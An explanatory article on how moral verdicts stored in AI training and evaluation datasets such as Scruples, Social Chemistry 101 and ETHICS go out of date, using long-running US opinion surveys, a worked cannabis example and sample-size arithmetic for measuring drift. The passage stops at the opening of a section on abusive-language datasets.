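# How stored moral verdicts in AI datasets go out of date, and how they can be revised

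## How AI systems store and use moral verdicts

Some AI systems answer questions about right and wrong using judgments that people recorded earlier. Researchers describe a situation, ask one or more people whether the behaviour in it is acceptable, and store the answer, or verdict, with the description. Developers use collections of verdicts to train language models (programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce new text), to test those models, and to look up similar cases when a new question comes in.

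Verdicts record social norms, which are a group's shared expectations about how its members should behave. A stored verdict becomes stale when the norm changes and the verdict no longer matches it. A system that relies on a stale verdict will pass on a view that the people who gave it may no longer hold.

An old dataset might hold the verdict "wrong" for a parent who uses cannabis at home after the children are asleep. This example is invented but plausible. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) prints nine rules about smoking drawn at random from its dataset, and one of them, "You shouldn't smoke weed," makes no exceptions.

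### What one record contains

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) includes a complete record. The record's title is a question about closing the door in a salesperson's face. In the text, which is a few paragraphs long, the writer describes cutting off a door-to-door insurance seller with "Sorry, not interested" and says a friend thought this was rude. A tag marks the story as a real event. Seven people thought the other party was in the wrong, and nobody chose any of the four remaining options. The record stores these votes as scores, and its label, "other", is the option with the most votes.

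The parts of a record that Lourie and colleagues list do not include a date. A footnote gives a six-month window for the collection as a whole, but the record doesn't show when in that window the seven people held this opinion, or who they were.

Each record in Social Chemistry 101 starts from a one-sentence situation, to which a paid online worker added a rule of thumb such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers then labelled the rule along twelve dimensions, including how bad or good the act is, what share of people would probably agree, and how much cultural pressure there is for or against it. One question asks how legal the act is "where you live". For cannabis, the answer depends on the state and the year. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the annotators lived in the United States, but the public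 version of the dataset leaves out their demographics. A user of the data therefore probably cannot tell whether an "illegal" label for cannabis came from a state that had legalised it.

Workers who label a rule in the dataset must record the judgment it expresses, even if they disagree with it. They can register dissent only by giving a low estimate of how many people would agree with the rule. This keeps controversial opinions in the data and marks them as controversial. But most of the rules had a single labeller, as Galarnyk and colleagues point out, so the mark usually rests on one person's guess about what other people think.

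### The main collections

The stories in Scruples come from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users reply with an abbreviation and usually an argument: YTA (you are the asshole), NTA (not the asshole), ESH (everyone sucks here), NAH (no assholes here) or INFO (more information needed). Eighteen hours after a post goes up, a bot tallies the comments and labels the post with the result. The forum's official verdict therefore reflects only the opinions of people who commented in those 18 hours.

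Lourie and colleagues counted the verdicts themselves instead of using the bot's label. They gathered posts from November 2018 to April 2019 and searched the direct replies to each post for the verdict abbreviations. This gave 32,766 stories with 626,714 individual judgments, and a median of eight judgments per story. Counting has an advantage over the bot's method because it preserves how readers split on each story. But two datasets drawn from the same forum can have different verdicts for the same post if one uses the forum's final label and the other uses the researchers' own count.

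Social Chemistry 101 is a larger dataset. Forbes and colleagues collected 104,000 situations and had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, write 292,000 rules of thumb about them. Galarnyk and colleagues say this work took place between November 2019 and May 2020. The situations were 32,000 titles from a Reddit forum for confessions, 30,000 titles from r/AmItheAsshole, 30,000 sentences from a corpus of short everyday stories, and 12,000 headlines from the American advice column "Dear Abby".

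Workers wrote the dataset's rules in 2019 and 2020, so it mostly does not carry the morals of decades-old advice letters. Forbes and colleagues took only headlines from the advice column, not the columnist's advice. They scraped every title in its online archive and filtered out announcements and holiday greetings, but they give no range of years, so the age of the headlines is unknown. An old headline can still bring in an old choice of subject, and sometimes an old judgment, as in "Pushy Party Guests Make Themselves Too Much at Home," where the wording already puts the guests at fault. That is a much weaker influence than a stored verdict from the same period would be. Forbes and colleagues also took only the titles of r/AmItheAsshole posts and ignored the community's votes.

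The instructions for writing the rules seem to have caused a more serious problem. Forbes and colleagues asked workers to explain the basics of good and bad behaviour as if to a five-year-old, in sentences that make sense without the original situation. Such sentences are easy to reuse, but they omit the circumstances behind each judgement. This makes it harder for a later reader to see why the worker judged that way and whether the same circumstances still hold.

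In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) presented the ETHICS dataset, which they built to measure how well language models predict widespread moral judgments. It covers justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. They hoped that the ability to predict such judgments might one day help to steer what chatbots say.

Much of this material was later combined in the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments used to train Delphi, a 2021 model that answered moral questions in a few words. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced Delphi, lists among the collection's sources Social Chemistry 101, the commonsense part of ETHICS, a set of short moral stories and a corpus about social bias. Crowd workers had supplied the judgments in all of these sources, and the Norm Bank took them over "as is", without anyone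 reviewing them again. A dataset can therefore be much newer than the judgments in it, and a developer who picks the newest one may be getting verdicts collected for an earlier one.

### Training on verdicts, or looking them up

A moral verdict can reach a model's answer by two routes, and the route matters greatly when someone later wants to change the verdict.

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until it tends to give the recorded judgments. For a situation *s*, the model assigns a probability *p*(*j* | *s*) to each possible judgment *j*, and training raises the sum of log *p*(*j* | *s*) over all the recorded pairs of situation and judgment. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, reconstructs Delphi's training in roughly this form and adds that the resulting model can only mimic the population that supplied the judgments. After training, the model answers without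 consulting the records. Its reply about the parent and the cannabis would draw on that case and thousands of others about drugs, parents and breaking the law, so an editor has no single entry to correct, and changing the answer requires more work on the model itself.

This blending also makes training useful. Forbes and colleagues trained several models on their rules and tested the models on new situations. Human raters scored the relevance of the resulting rules from 1 to 3. The best model, T5, scored 2.78, compared with 1.25 for rules picked at random. The researchers then used one of the models to produce rules for 50,000 political headlines from 2018. Workers' verdicts on subjects such as pickles and wedding invitations thus shaped moral comments on news that none of those workers had judged.

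The other route is retrieval. The records stay in a database, and when a question arrives, a program finds the most similar stored cases and passes them, with their verdicts, to whatever makes the decision. Forbes and colleagues included a crude version in the same experiment, a program that found the most similar stored situation and returned its rule unchanged. It scored 2.00 for relevance, well below the better trained models. It did not check whether the old case fitted the new one, but later systems do. Under retrieval, the cannabis verdict remains a line in a file that someone can find, read and replace, and the next question about cannabis will retrieve the replacement.

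Stored verdicts are also used to test models. *EALM* (2023), a paper on ethical alignment in conversational systems, describes a common way of using the ETHICS dataset, which is to train a model on one part and test it on another. If opinion has changed since the verdicts were collected, the test marks a model correct for repeating the old verdict and wrong for giving the current one.

### Precedent

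The idea of looking up old cases comes from law. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) adopts a definition of precedent as an earlier case that people take as an example or a rule for later ones. In an AI system, a precedent is a stored case with its verdict, which the system uses to decide similar cases later.

The legal practice of *stare decisis*, Latin for standing by what has been decided, requires judges to follow earlier decisions even when they disagree with them, although the US Supreme Court wrote in 2022 that it is "not an inexorable command".

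Caputo argues that training data plays the part in AI that precedent plays in law, because in both, patterns from past decisions guide and limit the next one. The comparison is good, but it overstates the quality of the data. A court's decision has a date, named judges and stated reasons, so a later court can ask whether those reasons still hold. The datasets described above mostly lack all three. Even on r/AmItheAsshole, where commenters do argue for their views, Scruples records each argument only as a vote.

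### Building a case repository

A case repository is a collection of case descriptions and verdicts that developers keep to guide an AI system. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sets out a process for building one and tries it on requests for legal advice. The verdicts in these cases are about the AI system's own conduct, specifically which kind of reply would be appropriate.

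The researchers began with 33 "seed" cases, many of them from a Reddit forum for legal questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what the company's legal strategy should be. In six online workshops in August 2023, the researchers showed 20 legal experts the cases with five types of reply, ranging from a refusal to a specific answer with facts. The experts discussed which types they would accept, and especially which details their choice depended on. For the game company, these details included where it operates and whether any of its users are minors.

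Next, a language model (GPT-4) rewrote the seed cases along these dimensions, producing a requested number of variants for a given case and dimension. For example, in one variant the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it separately, and in a third they share it with the company. Finally, members of the public rated the replies to each case from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, for possible harm to themselves and for possible harm to others who might ask the same thing. They could also repair variants that made no sense. Rating and repair were to continue until there were enough judgments, though Feng and colleagues were still looking for a way to measure when that point had been reached.

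A repository built this way would handle the cannabis question better than a bare rule does. Experts would presumably want to know whether the drug is legal where the family lives, how old the children are, and whether another adult in the house is sober. Each answer would become a separate case with its own ratings. If the law changed, a maintainer could at least see which cases depended on it.

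Feng and colleagues want the process to become iterative, with new cases added whenever a question has no close precedent, and they want experts and laypeople to keep updating what the system draws on. But they describe no step for withdrawing a verdict or putting a finished case before the public again. Because they keep the repository outside any particular model, several models can use it, and a correction would not require retraining. On the project's website, the University of Washington team adds that the people an AI tool affects should take part in setting its precedents, and lists the retrieval of cases for new questions as future work.

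### Deciding by case law grounding

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) proposes a three-step procedure for deciding a new case from past ones. First, a program retrieves the past cases closest to the new one by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. A person or a language model then marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applicable. Finally, the new case automatically gets the verdict that most of the chosen precedents have.

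Chen and Zhang tested this on posts from r/AmItheAsshole, using a dataset with the forum's final verdicts, and on the moderation of Reddit comments. For each task they deliberately chose 48 hard cases, of which copying the nearest neighbours got no more than half right. People who worked from precedents matched the forum's moral verdict 59.2% of the time, compared with 49.6% for people who worked from written guidelines, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The language model GPT-3.5 matched the verdict 87.5% of the time with precedents and 62.5% with guidelines, though Chen and Zhang caution that its training data may have included posts from the forum.

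Chen and Zhang's 2025 version replaced the moral verdicts with comment moderation in three Reddit communities and toxicity ratings by two groups of people. Precedents significantly outperformed written rules in four of the five groups, by 16 to 33 percentage points. In those four groups, precedents had this advantage only when they were binding. When participants read the same cases and then decided freely, they did no better than with the rules.

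These results support the claim that precedents help a system reproduce a community's decisions. They cannot show whether those decisions are still right, because accuracy is measured against stored decisions. In the 2025 version, the researchers shuffled each dataset at random and took both the precedents and the test cases from it, so the two are the same age on average. A system could score just as well if every verdict in the dataset had gone out of date in the same way.

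Binding precedents also cause a problem for a decision-maker whose views have changed. Suppose the parent's question arrives today and the program retrieves several old cannabis cases, all marked "wrong", and a case of a parent who drinks wine after bedtime, marked "acceptable". If the decision-maker now thinks of cannabis much as she thinks of wine, she can reach "acceptable" only by marking the cannabis cases as not applicable, although their facts are the closest match. She disagrees with the old verdicts, but the procedure gives her no way to register that. It treats past verdicts as "a reliable source of truth", which is a stricter form of *stare decisis* than courts practise.

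In the 2023 version, Chen and Zhang remark that socially constructed concepts often change without anyone explicitly overruling a past decision, and they take this as a reason to drop some of the checks that lawyers apply before relying on an old case. It could equally be a reason to keep them. The retrieval step compares texts without regard to when they were judged, so if nobody announces a change, a system could detect it only by checking the age and standing of a precedent.

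The procedure does show the precedents behind every decision, so a member of the community can dispute the choice of precedents or the verdict on one of them. To help people dispute a verdict, Chen and Zhang propose storing information about how it came about, such as the votes and the discussion. The parent could look up the old cannabis case and see who had voted "wrong" and why. Chen and Zhang set out no procedure for what should happen then, and until somebody changes the entry, the next parent who asks will get the same precedent.

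## How a stored verdict goes out of date

A stored verdict can remain an accurate record of what people thought after it has stopped being good guidance. If people in 2019 judged an act wrong, it will still be true in 2050 that they did, but the verdict is only useful to someone deciding what to do in 2050 if the judgment still holds. A system that repeats only the word "wrong" presents the old judgment as current advice without anyone checking whether it still applies.

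Whether a verdict is stale also depends on whose judgment it should represent. The cannabis verdict will stay useful to a historian studying the attitudes of 2019, but a parent who wants to know what people around her would think needs their current judgment. A verdict can go stale without the newer judgment being better. Someone who believes that a parent should never use cannabis with children in the house may be right even if most of the neighbours have come to disagree, but the verdict "wrong" would no longer represent those neighbours.

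### What can change

Sometimes only the attitude changes. A judge reads about the parent in 2019 and says "wrong". Some years later she reads the same text, with the same beliefs about the law and health, and says "acceptable". People usually mean this kind of change when they say morals have changed. It is also the hardest kind of ageing to prove, because an investigator has to rule out all the others first.

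The facts behind a judgment can change while the moral view stays the same. Suppose the judge objected in 2019 because the parent was breaking the law and could be arrested with two children asleep upstairs. *10 facts about Americans and marijuana* (Cerda and Gramlich, 2026) reports that Colorado and Washington became the first states to legalise recreational use in 2012, and that 24 states and the District of Columbia now allow it. About 53% of Americans live in a place where it is legal. New York legalised it in 2021, after workers had finished writing the rules in Social Chemistry 101, so the same judge, holding the same principle, would have much less to object to there today.

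Federal law on marijuana has changed only in part. In April 2026, the Department of Justice moved medical marijuana from Schedule I of the federal drug law to Schedule III, but recreational marijuana remains in Schedule I, according to Mondaq's *Cannabis And The Midterm Elections* (2026). Legal changes can also be reversed. Massachusetts and Idaho held votes in November 2026 on measures to repeal or restrict legalisation, but voters rejected them, according to Reisman's *Mass., Idaho Voters Defeat Anti-Cannabis Ballot Measures* (2026).

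Beliefs about health matter here as much as law. Gallup's *Americans' Views of Marijuana Effects Worsen* reports that 53% of Americans in 2022 thought marijuana had a positive effect on most people who use it, but two years later 51% thought the effect was negative. For the parent, legalisation weakens the old verdict while growing worry about the drug strengthens it. The verdict could stay at "wrong" while the reasons for it change entirely, and a dataset that stores verdicts without reasons would show no change.

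The words of a case can also come to describe a different act. One reader may take "uses cannabis" to mean smoking a joint. But Gallup's *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low* reports that 17% of adults smoke marijuana and 15% consume it in edibles, so another reader may well picture eating a gummy. A parent who eats gummies makes no smoke, but keeps something in the house that a child could mistake for a sweet. If the act that readers usually picture changes, people who judge the same text in different years are judging different acts.

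Pollsters reword their questions as language ages. Since 2001, Gallup has asked about the morality of "homosexual behavior", then "homosexual relations", and now "gay or lesbian relations" (Gallup, 2026). A stored case keeps its original wording unless somebody edits it, and the edit may change how people answer.

Finally, the population whose views a verdict represents can change. Cerda and Gramlich found that 63% of adults under 30 want marijuana legal for both medical and recreational use, compared with 34% of those aged 75 and over. If a chatbot began with students and later spread to retirees, it would be giving its verdict on cannabis to a less permissive group, even though nobody had changed their mind. The population also changes when a developer launches a system in another country, or when older people die and younger ones grow up.

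These changes call for different repairs, and a maintainer who misidentifies one will probably waste effort. Asking a thousand new people about the parent does little good if the description omits the state she lives in. Adding the state before asking anyone would take less work and be more informative.

### What long surveys show

Surveys that repeat the same question for decades are the best evidence of how quickly a moral judgment can go out of date. The table gives three American series. The cannabis figures come from Gallup polls that Cerda and Gramlich collected. The affairs figures come from Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* and, for 2026, from Catholic World Report's *Gallup poll* (2026).

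| Share of US adults who say that... | First reading | Later reading | Latest reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| marijuana should be legal | 12% (1969) | 70% (2023) | 64% (2025) |
| gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | 40% (2001) | 71% (2022) | 62% (2026) |
| married men and women having an affair is morally acceptable | 7% (2001) | 8% (2025) | 7% (2026) |

The cannabis question is about law, so it is only a rough guide to what people think of the parent. Someone can want the drug legal and still think that parents shouldn't use it. Still, the series suggests that an old verdict isn't necessarily out of date. Gallup found 64% and 66% in favour of legalisation in two 2019 polls, and 64% in October 2025. By this measure, a verdict from 2019 looked a little out of date in 2023 but matched public opinion again by 2025. Results from Pew's surveys, which separate medical from recreational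 use, have been fairly steady since 2019.

The biggest change for the parent since workers wrote the rules in Social Chemistry 101 is probably the law where she lives. It is also possible that "You shouldn't smoke weed" never represented most Americans' views. In that case the problem is poor sampling, which a search for drift would not reveal.

Support for legalising cannabis rose to 28% in 1977, fell to 23% by 1985, and did not reach 31% until 2000. Someone revising a collection of verdicts in 1985 might reasonably have concluded that tolerance of cannabis was a fad of the seventies.

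The question about same-sex relations is a better match for a moral verdict, because Gallup asks people to set aside what the law should be and say whether something is "morally acceptable or morally wrong". The share answering "morally wrong" fell from 53% in 2001 to 25% in 2022. Gallup switched to the present wording between 2008 and 2009, when acceptance moved only from 48% to 49%, so the new wording probably explains little of the overall rise. A system that learned the majority view in 2001 would, twenty years later, have given an answer most Americans rejected.

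Acceptance of affairs, by contrast, has stayed within about a point of 7% at each of these readings. Gallup's 2025 review found that adults under 35 were the least accepting age group, so there is no sign that a more tolerant generation is coming. A 2001 verdict that infidelity is wrong needs no revision today. A verdict's age alone is therefore a poor test of whether it is out of date, since two verdicts given on the same day can go out of date at very different rates.

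### Recent reversals

Old permissions can go out of date, just as old condemnations can. Until a few years ago, these surveys mostly showed moral attitudes in America loosening, but there were exceptions. Almost two-thirds of Americans found medical testing on animals acceptable in 2001, and by 2025 slightly fewer than half did. Since about 2022, exceptions have become more common.

The share of Americans who consider same-sex relations morally acceptable has fallen nine points from its 2022 peak. The 2026 figure has a margin of error of ±5 points. If the 2022 figure was about as precise, the margin on the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about seven points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall. The two-point drop between 2025 and 2026 could easily be noise. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) traces most of the decline to Republicans, whose acceptance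 fell 21 points in four years, to 35%. Democrats' acceptance, at 81%, has hardly changed.

Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that moral acceptance of five of the twenty behaviours it tracks fell by six to nine points in the year to May 2026. Acceptance of having a baby outside marriage fell from 67% to 58%, and acceptance of gambling from 63% to 57%. Acceptance of birth control fell from 90% to 83%, after barely changing since Gallup first asked about it in 2012. A maintainer who had relied on more than a decade of data to mark birth control as settled would have been surprised. One year is too short to know whether the drop will last.

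Opinion sometimes shifts back far enough to make an outdated verdict current again. Gallup (2026) also asked how important it is that parents who have a child together marry. The share answering "very important" was 38% in 2013, 29% in 2020 and 39% in 2026. Gallup lists the 2013 figure separately, for comparison, so the match between 2013 and 2026 is loose. Even so, a maintainer who deleted a 2013 verdict in 2020 because opinion had changed might now want to restore it.

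Support for the death penalty rose and fell over a longer period. Angelus News' *Poll* reports that it went from 42% in 1966 to 80% in 1994, then down to 49% in October 2026. The norm that parents should vaccinate their children has weakened and may since have steadied. In 2001, 94% of adults called childhood vaccination extremely or very important. WWNR Radio's *More Americans call childhood vaccines extremely important, Gallup finds* puts the share at 69% in 2024 and 72% in 2026.

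### How a population's judgment moves

A population can change its judgment although no member of it does. Each year some adults die and some teenagers turn eighteen. If a fraction *r* of the adult population is replaced each year, and the entrants approve of something at rate *e* while the leavers approved at rate *l*, then approval changes by

*r* × (*e* − *l*)

a year. Suppose 2% of adults are replaced each year, 80% of the entrants approve of the parent's evening cannabis, and 40% of the leavers did. Approval rises by 0.02 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points a year, though nobody changes their mind. That is too little to notice from one year to the next, but it makes eight points in a decade. The pace slackens eventually, because the people who leave in later years come from more approving generations.

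Generational replacement is slow, and its direction is fairly easy to foresee from the gap between young and old. It cannot explain all of a fast change. Americans' acceptance of same-sex relations rose 31 points in the 21 years to 2022, or about 1.5 points a year. In 2026, 81% of adults under 35 and 48% of those over 54 found such relations acceptable, a gap of 33 points. If the gap between people entering and leaving the adult population were the same size, replacing 2% of adults a year would raise acceptance by about 0.7 points a year, or 14 points over the period. The two age groups are only a rough match for those entering and leaving, and the gap may have been wider in earlier years. But the gap would have had to average about 74 points for replacement to produce the whole rise, so a good many Americans must have changed their minds.

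*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two accounts of why people's survey answers change over time. In the first, adults update their beliefs when they meet new information. In the second, early experience settles people's dispositions, and their later answers only fluctuate around them.

The accounts predict different things about a person who answers the same question three times. Suppose she opposes legal cannabis at the first interview and supports it at the second. If she has changed her mind, her third answer should resemble the second. If the change was temporary, her first answer should predict the third just as well as her second does. Kiley and Vaisey ran this comparison on 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that re-interviewed groups of respondents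 between 2006 and 2014. The results were mixed, but fit the settled dispositions account somewhat better. Most of the change was either short-lived or a product of measurement error. Lasting change was more likely among younger people and on high-profile public issues.

The rise in acceptance of same-sex relations is consistent with this. Replacement might account for 14 points of the rise, which leaves 17, or about 0.8 points a year. That requires a net eight adults in every thousand to change their minds for good each year. Over the four years for which the General Social Survey followed each group, that adds up to about 3% of respondents. Nearly everyone can therefore look settled in a study of that length while the population is on its way to reversing its verdict. Same-sex relations were also the sort of high-profile issue on which Kiley and Vaisey found more lasting change.

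Other researchers think that short studies miss some changes in attitude. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels and cites growing evidence that attitudes shift after major life transitions, such as becoming a parent. In the cannabis case, a student who sees little wrong in the story may judge it differently once she has a toddler. But if every generation becomes stricter when it has children, the arrival of new, more lenient students offsets the change, and the national figure stays the same. So a stored verdict that represents the whole population can stay current even when many individuals change their minds, while one that represents a single person, or a group of annotators followed over time, would go out of date.

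*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that much of this disagreement comes from asking whether people change, when the useful question is how much. That seems to be the useful question for stored verdicts too, since a maintainer doesn't need to know which theory of attitudes is true, only whether enough people have changed their views in the same direction to alter the answer.

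Opinion can also move suddenly. If 2% of a group turns over in a year, replacement can lower approval by at most two points in that year, even if every leaver approved and every entrant disapproves. Gallup's *Americans Much More Positive About Progress on Drugs* reports that Republican support for legal marijuana fell 13 points in the year to October 2025. Some of that fall may be sampling error, and some may come from people joining or leaving the party. The rest must come from people changing their minds. Replacement was if anything pushing support up nationally, because younger adults favour legalisation more than older ones.

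Identifying the cause of a sudden shift in values is much harder than detecting the shift. People in several Soviet successor states turned towards traditional values and a concern with economic and physical security after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s. The collapse is a fairly convincing explanation, since it was enormous and came before the shift.

The latest Gallup poll on the death penalty is weak evidence that opinion has changed. Support fell below a majority for the first time since 1971, but it was only three points lower than the previous year's 52%, and Gallup regards the two figures as statistically similar. Interviewing also began the day after a failed execution in Tennessee. A maintainer who rewrote a verdict on capital punishment as soon as the poll came out would have been reacting to a change that may not reflect any real shift in opinion.

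### Countries moving apart

All of these series are American, and other countries have not followed the same path. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev, 2024) studied surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had grown further apart. They diverged most over tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries, however, tended to become more alike.

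In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) used the World Values Survey to track 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023, as a baseline for testing language models. They placed each country on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a focus on survival to a focus on self-expression. They then divided the straight-line distance between a country's first and last positions by the full length of its path. The result is 1 if the country moved in a straight line without turning back, and close to 0 if it ended near where it started.

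Ten countries moved in a fairly steady direction, four barely moved, and seven appeared to reverse direction. The surveys were not enough to determine the pattern in the other nineteen, even though each country had three or four large national surveys, which is more data than most collections of moral verdicts will ever have.

When countries' views diverge, a verdict can become less accurate in one country and more accurate in another. A single worldwide entry for the cannabis case cannot match both publics, because revising it to suit one makes it less accurate for the other. Jackson and Medvedev's finding about neighbours suggests that a regional entry might stay accurate longer than a global one, though their surveys measure broad values and provide little evidence about any particular act.

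### Expert verdicts age too

Expert judgment may be no more durable than public opinion. Feng and colleagues asked lawyers which replies an AI system should give to legal questions, and a developer could ask doctors the same about medical questions. Two surveys of American doctors show how such answers might have gone out of date.

In *What to Tell Cancer Patients* (1961), Donald Oken asked doctors at a Chicago hospital about their usual policy when a patient had cancer. About 90% preferred not to tell the patient. In *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), Dennis Novack and colleagues sent the same questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97% preferred to tell the patient.

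The second survey took place at a different hospital, and most of the staff didn't answer it. Perhaps those who believed in openness were more likely to reply. But even if all 435 who didn't reply preferred to keep the diagnosis from patients, about 256 out of 699, or 37%, would still favour telling them, which is several times the figure in 1961. The low response rate therefore cannot account for the whole reversal, although part of it could reflect a difference between the two hospitals.

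The verdict probably went out of date for several reasons at once. Cancer treatment had improved, so the disease was less often fatal, and the word "cancer" presumably frightened people less. Younger doctors had replaced older ones, and attitudes to a patient's right to know had changed. We cannot tell from the two surveys how much each change contributed.

Doctors in both surveys most often gave clinical experience as the basis for their policy, although the surveys were less than twenty years apart and the policies were opposite. A developer who asked doctors for their reasons as well as their verdicts in 1961 would have recorded a respectable reason and had no warning that the verdict would change. Measuring agreement would not have helped either, since nine in ten doctors supported the policy that most doctors later rejected.

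## Measuring drift in crowdsourced moral judgments

To show that a collection of moral verdicts has drifted, a researcher needs comparable people to judge the same cases, worded the same way, at two dates. The two surveys of doctors came close to this, but they covered staff at different hospitals.

To measure drift in the cannabis verdict, researchers would show the original description of the parent, unchanged, to new judges who resemble the old ones in age, income and location, with the same instructions and answer options. If the share who say "wrong" has fallen by more than chance would explain, opinion among people of that kind has probably changed.

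Nobody seems to have published such a re-annotation for Social Chemistry 101, Scruples, ETHICS or any other major norm dataset. Without one, any claim about how many of their verdicts are out of date is a guess.

### Old cases, new judges

The closest thing to a second round of judgments comes from research on social influence. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) took 135 dilemmas posted on r/AmItheAsshole by April 2020, along with 54,827 verdicts from the forum. They registered their plan in July 2025 and presented the dilemmas to 2,159 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each participant judged two dilemmas before learning anything about how the forum had voted.

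This gives new verdicts on old cases, but the two groups of judges aren't comparable. The participants' average age was 38.7, whereas the magazine Nautilus reports that the forum's users skew towards ages 18 to 29. Forum users also choose which stories to comment on and can read other people's comments first, while the participants got two stories at random. Any of these differences could explain a disagreement between the groups. Each story also had an average of 406 forum verdicts but only about 32 new ones, and a percentage based on 32 people has a margin of error of roughly 17 points.

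In the experiment, participants in the control group judged each story, did an unrelated task, and judged it again. In 5.3% of cases they changed their verdict or became less confident, although they had learned nothing new. The figure was 15.9% among participants who saw how the forum had split, and 27.3% among those who learned from the split that they were in the minority. Chen and colleagues showed these people only percentages, not arguments. This suggests that a maintainer who runs a second round by showing new judges the old verdict and asking whether it still holds will probably pull some of them towards it, and so find less drift than there is.

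A small part of Social Chemistry 101 looks like the best starting point for a real test. Fifty people, instead of the usual one, labeled each of 400 rules, a hundred from each of the dataset's four sources. Galarnyk and colleagues obtained these people's gender, age and income from the dataset's creators, so a researcher could recruit new judges to match. But only 100 people supplied all of these labels, so a few eccentric workers could have skewed many rules at once.

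Including some cases on which opinion is known to be steady, such as extramarital affairs, would also help. If the new judges were far more tolerant of affairs than the old ones, the researcher should suspect the recruitment or the instructions before concluding that moral opinion has changed.

### How many judges a test needs

Suppose 60% of people once approved of some act and 50% approve now. To detect the change by asking separate groups at the two dates, a researcher needs about

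*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people in each group, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of approval. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of the cases in which nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real change of this size four times out of five. With 0.6 and 0.5, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 judges per date.

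No major norm dataset has close to 385 judges for a typical case. The median story in Scruples has eight judgments. Lourie and colleagues also built a companion set of paired actions, in which five workers per pair, or ten for test pairs, chose the less ethical action. Even the 400 well-covered rules in Social Chemistry 101 could reveal only a large change. With fifty judges at each date, a fall from 60% would have to be about 27 points for the test to have the same chance of detecting it. The test could detect a change like the one in attitudes to same-sex relations since 2001, but not most of the others that national surveys have recorded.

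A single label from 2019 or 2020 is weak evidence of what people thought then, and hiring more judges for the second round can't fix that. If 70% of people call an act wrong at both dates, and one person judges it at each date, the chance that the two disagree is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. Someone who re-annotated thousands of such acts with one new worker each would find that about 42% of the verdicts had flipped, and might report rapid moral change even though nobody had changed their mind.

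Finding out whether a collection has drifted on average takes far fewer new judgments. A researcher could draw 385 rules at random and compare the one old judgment of each with one new judgment, each from a different person. If approval across the sample had fallen from 60% to 50%, this would usually detect it, provided that the old labels also came from many different people. But an average can hide changes that cancel out. Since 2001, Americans have become more accepting of same-sex relations and less accepting of medical tests on animals, so a collection with equal numbers of cases about each might show no drift.

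Testing every rule separately can produce false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a researcher who tested all 400 well-covered rules would expect about 20 to appear to have changed even if none had. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but require still more judges. Collecting 385 new judgments for each of the full 292,000 rules would require about 112 million judgments, so researchers would realistically have to choose which rules to re-annotate.

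Surveying the same people again reduces the number needed, because each person's new answer can be compared with their old one. If 14% of a panel moved from approval to disapproval and 4% moved the other way, again a net fall of ten points, a panel of about 140 would be enough to detect it. However, a panel measures change only among its own ageing members, which may differ from change in the population.

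### Models against old labels

Without a second round, one could compare the old labels with a recent language model's answers. Galarnyk and colleagues made this comparison to find out which demographic groups the models resembled, rather than to measure drift. In August 2024 they asked eleven models what share of people would agree with each of the 400 rules, and measured how far each answer was from the workers' most common one on a five-step scale. They list as a limitation that norms may have changed in the more than four years between the labels and the models' answers.

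The results can't show whether moral judgments drifted. On the rules from the confessions forum, GPT-3.5 Turbo was 1.73 steps from the workers with a bare prompt and 0.61 steps away when the prompt explained the options in a table. Llama-3.1-8B went from 0.77 to 2.56 steps away when the researchers added descriptions of the options as ordinary text. Since the layout of a question can move a model by more than a full step, these distances can't reveal a few years of moral change. The models also learned from text of many dates, quite possibly including the dataset itself, so they can't stand in for a sample of people in 2024.

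Agreement among the human workers was also no better than chance. Galarnyk and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and got −0.032. This may be partly because the question asked workers to guess what other people think, which is harder than giving their own view. A different worker on the same day could easily have given a different label, so it is even harder to attribute a later disagreement to the passage of time.

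### Abusive-language datasets

Researchers who build detectors for online abuse have measured the effects of time more directly. Judging a post abusive also means judging how people should behave, so their results may look like evidence of moral drift.

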